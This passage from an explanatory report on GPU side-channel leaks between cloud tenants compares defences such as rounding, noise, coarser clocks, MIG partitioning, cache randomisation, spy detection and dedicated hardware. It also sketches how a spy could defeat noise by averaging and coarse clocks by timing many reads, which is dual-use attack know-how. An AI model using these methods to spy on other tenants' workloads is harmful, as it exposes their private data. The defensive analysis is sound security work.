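Restricting the meters also meant that ordinary Linux users needed administrator rights to run programs that measure energy use. If a provider restricted GPU meters in the same way, tenants would lose an easy way to find inefficient code or report their energy use. The provider could give them a daily total instead, which would be enough for billing but would hide when each job ran. On a shared card, it would also have to estimate each tenant's share, which is difficult.

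### Rounding, noise and coarse clocks

Some readings, such as the amount of free GPU memory, are too useful to programs to remove. In Naghibijouybari and colleagues' tests, rounding this figure to steps of 8 MB was a far better defence than limiting how often a spy could read it. Rounding also has little downside, since few programs need a more exact figure.

Random noise is weaker than it looks, because a spy can average it out. If each reading contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has an error of about

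$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a provider adds noise of 20 watts to an A100's power reading, and two models differ by 5 watts on average. A single reading is nearly useless to the spy, but averaging 400 readings cuts the error to 1 watt. This takes 40 seconds at ten new readings a second. Noise works better against short events that the spy sees only once.

Steady activity avoids this problem because it leaves no difference for the spy to recover by averaging. When Song and colleagues had the victim write constantly to main memory, their spy could only guess. The random memory barriers that Gu and colleagues suggest would have to be frequent enough to mask the model's own launches.

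A provider might instead try to make clocks less precise, since most timing attacks need a precise clock. The barrier attack seems easy to block this way because it depends on a delay of 11 clock cycles, about 7 nanoseconds on a GPU running at 1.5 GHz. A clock that advanced once a microsecond couldn't measure a delay that short.

A spy could respond to a coarser clock by timing 1,000 reads in a row instead of one. If the neighbour launched kernels throughout, the reads would take about 7 microseconds longer in total, which the spy could detect even with the coarse clock. Each measurement would last about a millisecond, much shorter than the 60 milliseconds GPT-Neo takes per token. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the clock far coarser, and even then the spy might time the reads without it, by counting in a loop while another part of its program read memory.

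Restricting access to clocks would also affect legitimate programs, such as machine-learning software, which often times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest. NVIDIA's confidential mode lacked one set of GPU timing functions in August 2025, but NVIDIA listed them as something it might add later, so the omission looks like an unfinished feature rather than a deliberate defence. The list of restrictions doesn't mention the cycle counter that GPU programs can read directly.

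### Dividing shared hardware

Preventing contention between tenants is easier than hiding the signal it produces. Hardware designers can prevent it by giving each tenant a private part of a component or fixed times at which to use it.

MIG's division of the L2 cache is the best-tested example of partitioning, and it prevented leaks in nearly all of Gu and colleagues' experiments. The TLB on Ampere cards and the access counters on Grace Hopper leaked information because MIG didn't divide them.

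Dividing a GPU into instances wastes some hardware even when every tenant is busy. Seven of the smallest instances on a 40 GB A100 use seven eighths of its memory, which leaves 5 GB idle. The waste is greater when tenants come and go.

A link such as the PCIe bus is harder to partition, but the hardware could give each instance fixed time slots on it. Suppose seven instances share a link that carries 28 GB per second. Today, a tenant could load a 14 GB model in half a second if the others were idle. With equal fixed slots, it would take 3.5 seconds, whether or not the others were using the link.

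Lending out unused slots puts idle GPU time to use, but it makes a tenant's speed depend again on how busy the neighbours are, so the leak returns. NVIDIA's scheduling policies for time-sliced vGPUs involve the same choice between leaving slots idle and lending them out.

Changing the shares slowly would be a compromise. If the hardware adjusted them once a minute, a neighbour could learn whether the clinic had been busy during the last minute, but not the length of an answer that took two seconds. The clinic would have to wait up to a minute for more capacity, which might be acceptable for a long training job but not for a sudden rush of questions.

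### Randomising shared hardware

Designers can also leave a cache or TLB shared but make its layout unpredictable. If each tenant's addresses were assigned to sets in a secret order that changed regularly, a spy could still see that something had displaced its entries, but it couldn't compare the pattern with earlier recordings because the same work would affect different sets each time.

This would probably have made Jin and colleagues' website attack much harder, because their classifier relied on programs getting the same addresses every time they started. Even choosing new random addresses at each start, which ordinary GPUs already allow, might have spoiled many of the recordings.

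Randomising the cache would do less to hide whether the player in the game was moving, because movement increased the total number of displaced entries, and shuffling the sets doesn't change that total. It also does nothing about delays on a bus. One advantage is that tenants can still use the whole cache when their neighbours are idle, though changing the layout forces them to reload whatever the cache held.

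Nazaraliyev and colleagues haven't tested their proposals to divide the access counters and isolate the driver. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to divide the TLB is also untested, so the slowdown and extra chip area these fixes would cause are unknown.

### Detecting a spy

A provider could monitor GPUs for signs of spying instead of trying to prevent leaks. GPUGuard (2019) uses performance counters to detect unusual contention between programs on a GPU, then separates them. This could use the hardware more efficiently than permanent separation, because tenants would keep sharing it until something looked suspicious.

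*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses counters to check whether a program is still doing what its owner intended. It records a trusted run, divides it into short segments, and compares later runs with it one segment at a time. To show where each kernel begins and ends, it adds tiny marker kernels that use a rare memory operation, which is in effect a covert channel set up by the defender.

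The detection software was tested on a V100 and an RTX 4060 against buffer overflows, Rowhammer, an attack that redirects a program's execution, and attacks that slow a program down. In the best cases, under controlled conditions, it caught every attack without a false alarm. A proposed hardware version slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but a GPU maker would have to build it into the GPU.

The four attacks in those tests all change what the victim's program does or how fast it runs. None involved spying, and a spy who times their own reads might hardly affect the victim. ShadowScope could even help a spy who watches for kernel launches. If it put a marker before and after every kernel, the markers would show where each real kernel started, and GPT-Neo's launches would rise from about 19,000 to about 57,000.

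Counter-based detection also conflicts with confidential mode, which turns off the performance counters that the software version of ShadowScope needs. This version's monitor must also run within the same GPU program as the code it checks, so it can't inspect a neighbour's program directly.

*Behind Bars* supports Nazaraliyev and colleagues' warning that a detector in one MIG instance would probably miss a spy in another. The counters in *Behind Bars* picked up a neighbour's kernel launches but not its ordinary reads and writes. A detector in the clinic's instance could therefore pick up a harmless neighbour running a language model and miss a spy timing its own reads.

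The provider is in a better position than a tenant because it could monitor every instance from the host. Zhang and colleagues' TLB monitor doesn't need counters, but it occupies a whole MIG instance, which is a seventh of what the provider could rent out on a card with seven instances.

### Renting a whole GPU or server

The simplest way to stop neighbours from watching is not to have any. Suppose seven clinics each need a tenth of a GPU's computing power. They could share one card with seven MIG instances, rent a GPU each, or rent an eight-GPU server each. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, the costs would be:

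| Arrangement | GPUs in use | Average utilisation | Cost per clinic per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card split seven ways | 1 | 70% | About $0.29 |
| A whole GPU each | 7 | 10% | $2 |
| A whole server each | 56 | 1.25% | $16 |

A clinic with only one small model would pay seven times as much for its own GPU and 56 times as much for its own server. Real prices would differ, and a clinic with a whole GPU could use the spare capacity for other work.

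Giving the clinic a whole GPU removes more known leaks than any other single step. The clinic would no longer share caches, TLBs, access counters or video engines with other tenants, or take turns with them on the GPU, and the card's sensors would show only the clinic's work. It could still share PCIe switches, NVLink connections and main memory with tenants on other GPUs, which matters mainly if its model doesn't fit on one GPU.

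Renting a whole server also removes these leaks. Some customers already do so because a large model may need all eight GPUs. NVIDIA lists dedicated hosts as an option for confidential computing and recommends them for AI labs and model providers. The server would still share the building's power and cooling with others, but an ordinary cloud tenant could not have carried out the published attacks that exploit this sharing.

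Providers could also offer an intermediate option by putting tenants on separate memory controllers, as Song and colleagues did. On an eight-GPU server with two CPUs, a provider could give each tenant one CPU, its memory and the four nearest GPUs. That would cost half as much as a whole server, though the provider would still need to isolate the tenants from each other on NVLink. A tenant who needs only one GPU would pay for three unused ones, so this best suits models already spread over several GPUs.

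### The measures compared

In the table below, "tested" means researchers measured the effect, "claimed" means it comes from the vendor's documentation, and "inferred" means it follows from how the hardware works but nobody appears to have tested it.

| Measure | Sensor readings and counters | Delays from sharing | Traces in caches and TLBs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding power and temperature from vGPU guests | Removes those readings (claimed) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
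| Rounding free memory to 8 MB | Website precision falls to about 7% (tested) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
| Equal or fixed turns on a vGPU | No effect (inferred) | Turn lengths hardly vary (tested) | TLB traces probably remain (inferred) |
| MIG | Card's power still readable in a container (tested) | PCIe delays remain, as do barrier delays (tested) | Protects L2 cache, but not the TLB on Ampere (tested) |
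| TLB monitor in a spare MIG instance | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Disrupts a covert channel on Ampere (tested) |
| Separate memory controllers | No effect (inferred) | Main-memory delays almost vanish (tested) | No effect (inferred) |
| Whole GPU | NVLink counters can leak between VMs (tested) | Main-memory delays remain (tested between processes) | Removes traces on the card (inferred) |
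| Whole GPU with confidential computing | Disables performance counters (claimed) | PCIe and main-memory delays may remain (inferred) | Mitigates cache and TLB side channels (claimed) |
| Whole server | Removes neighbours' access (inferred) | Removes delays within the server (inferred) | Removes traces from neighbours' view (inferred) |
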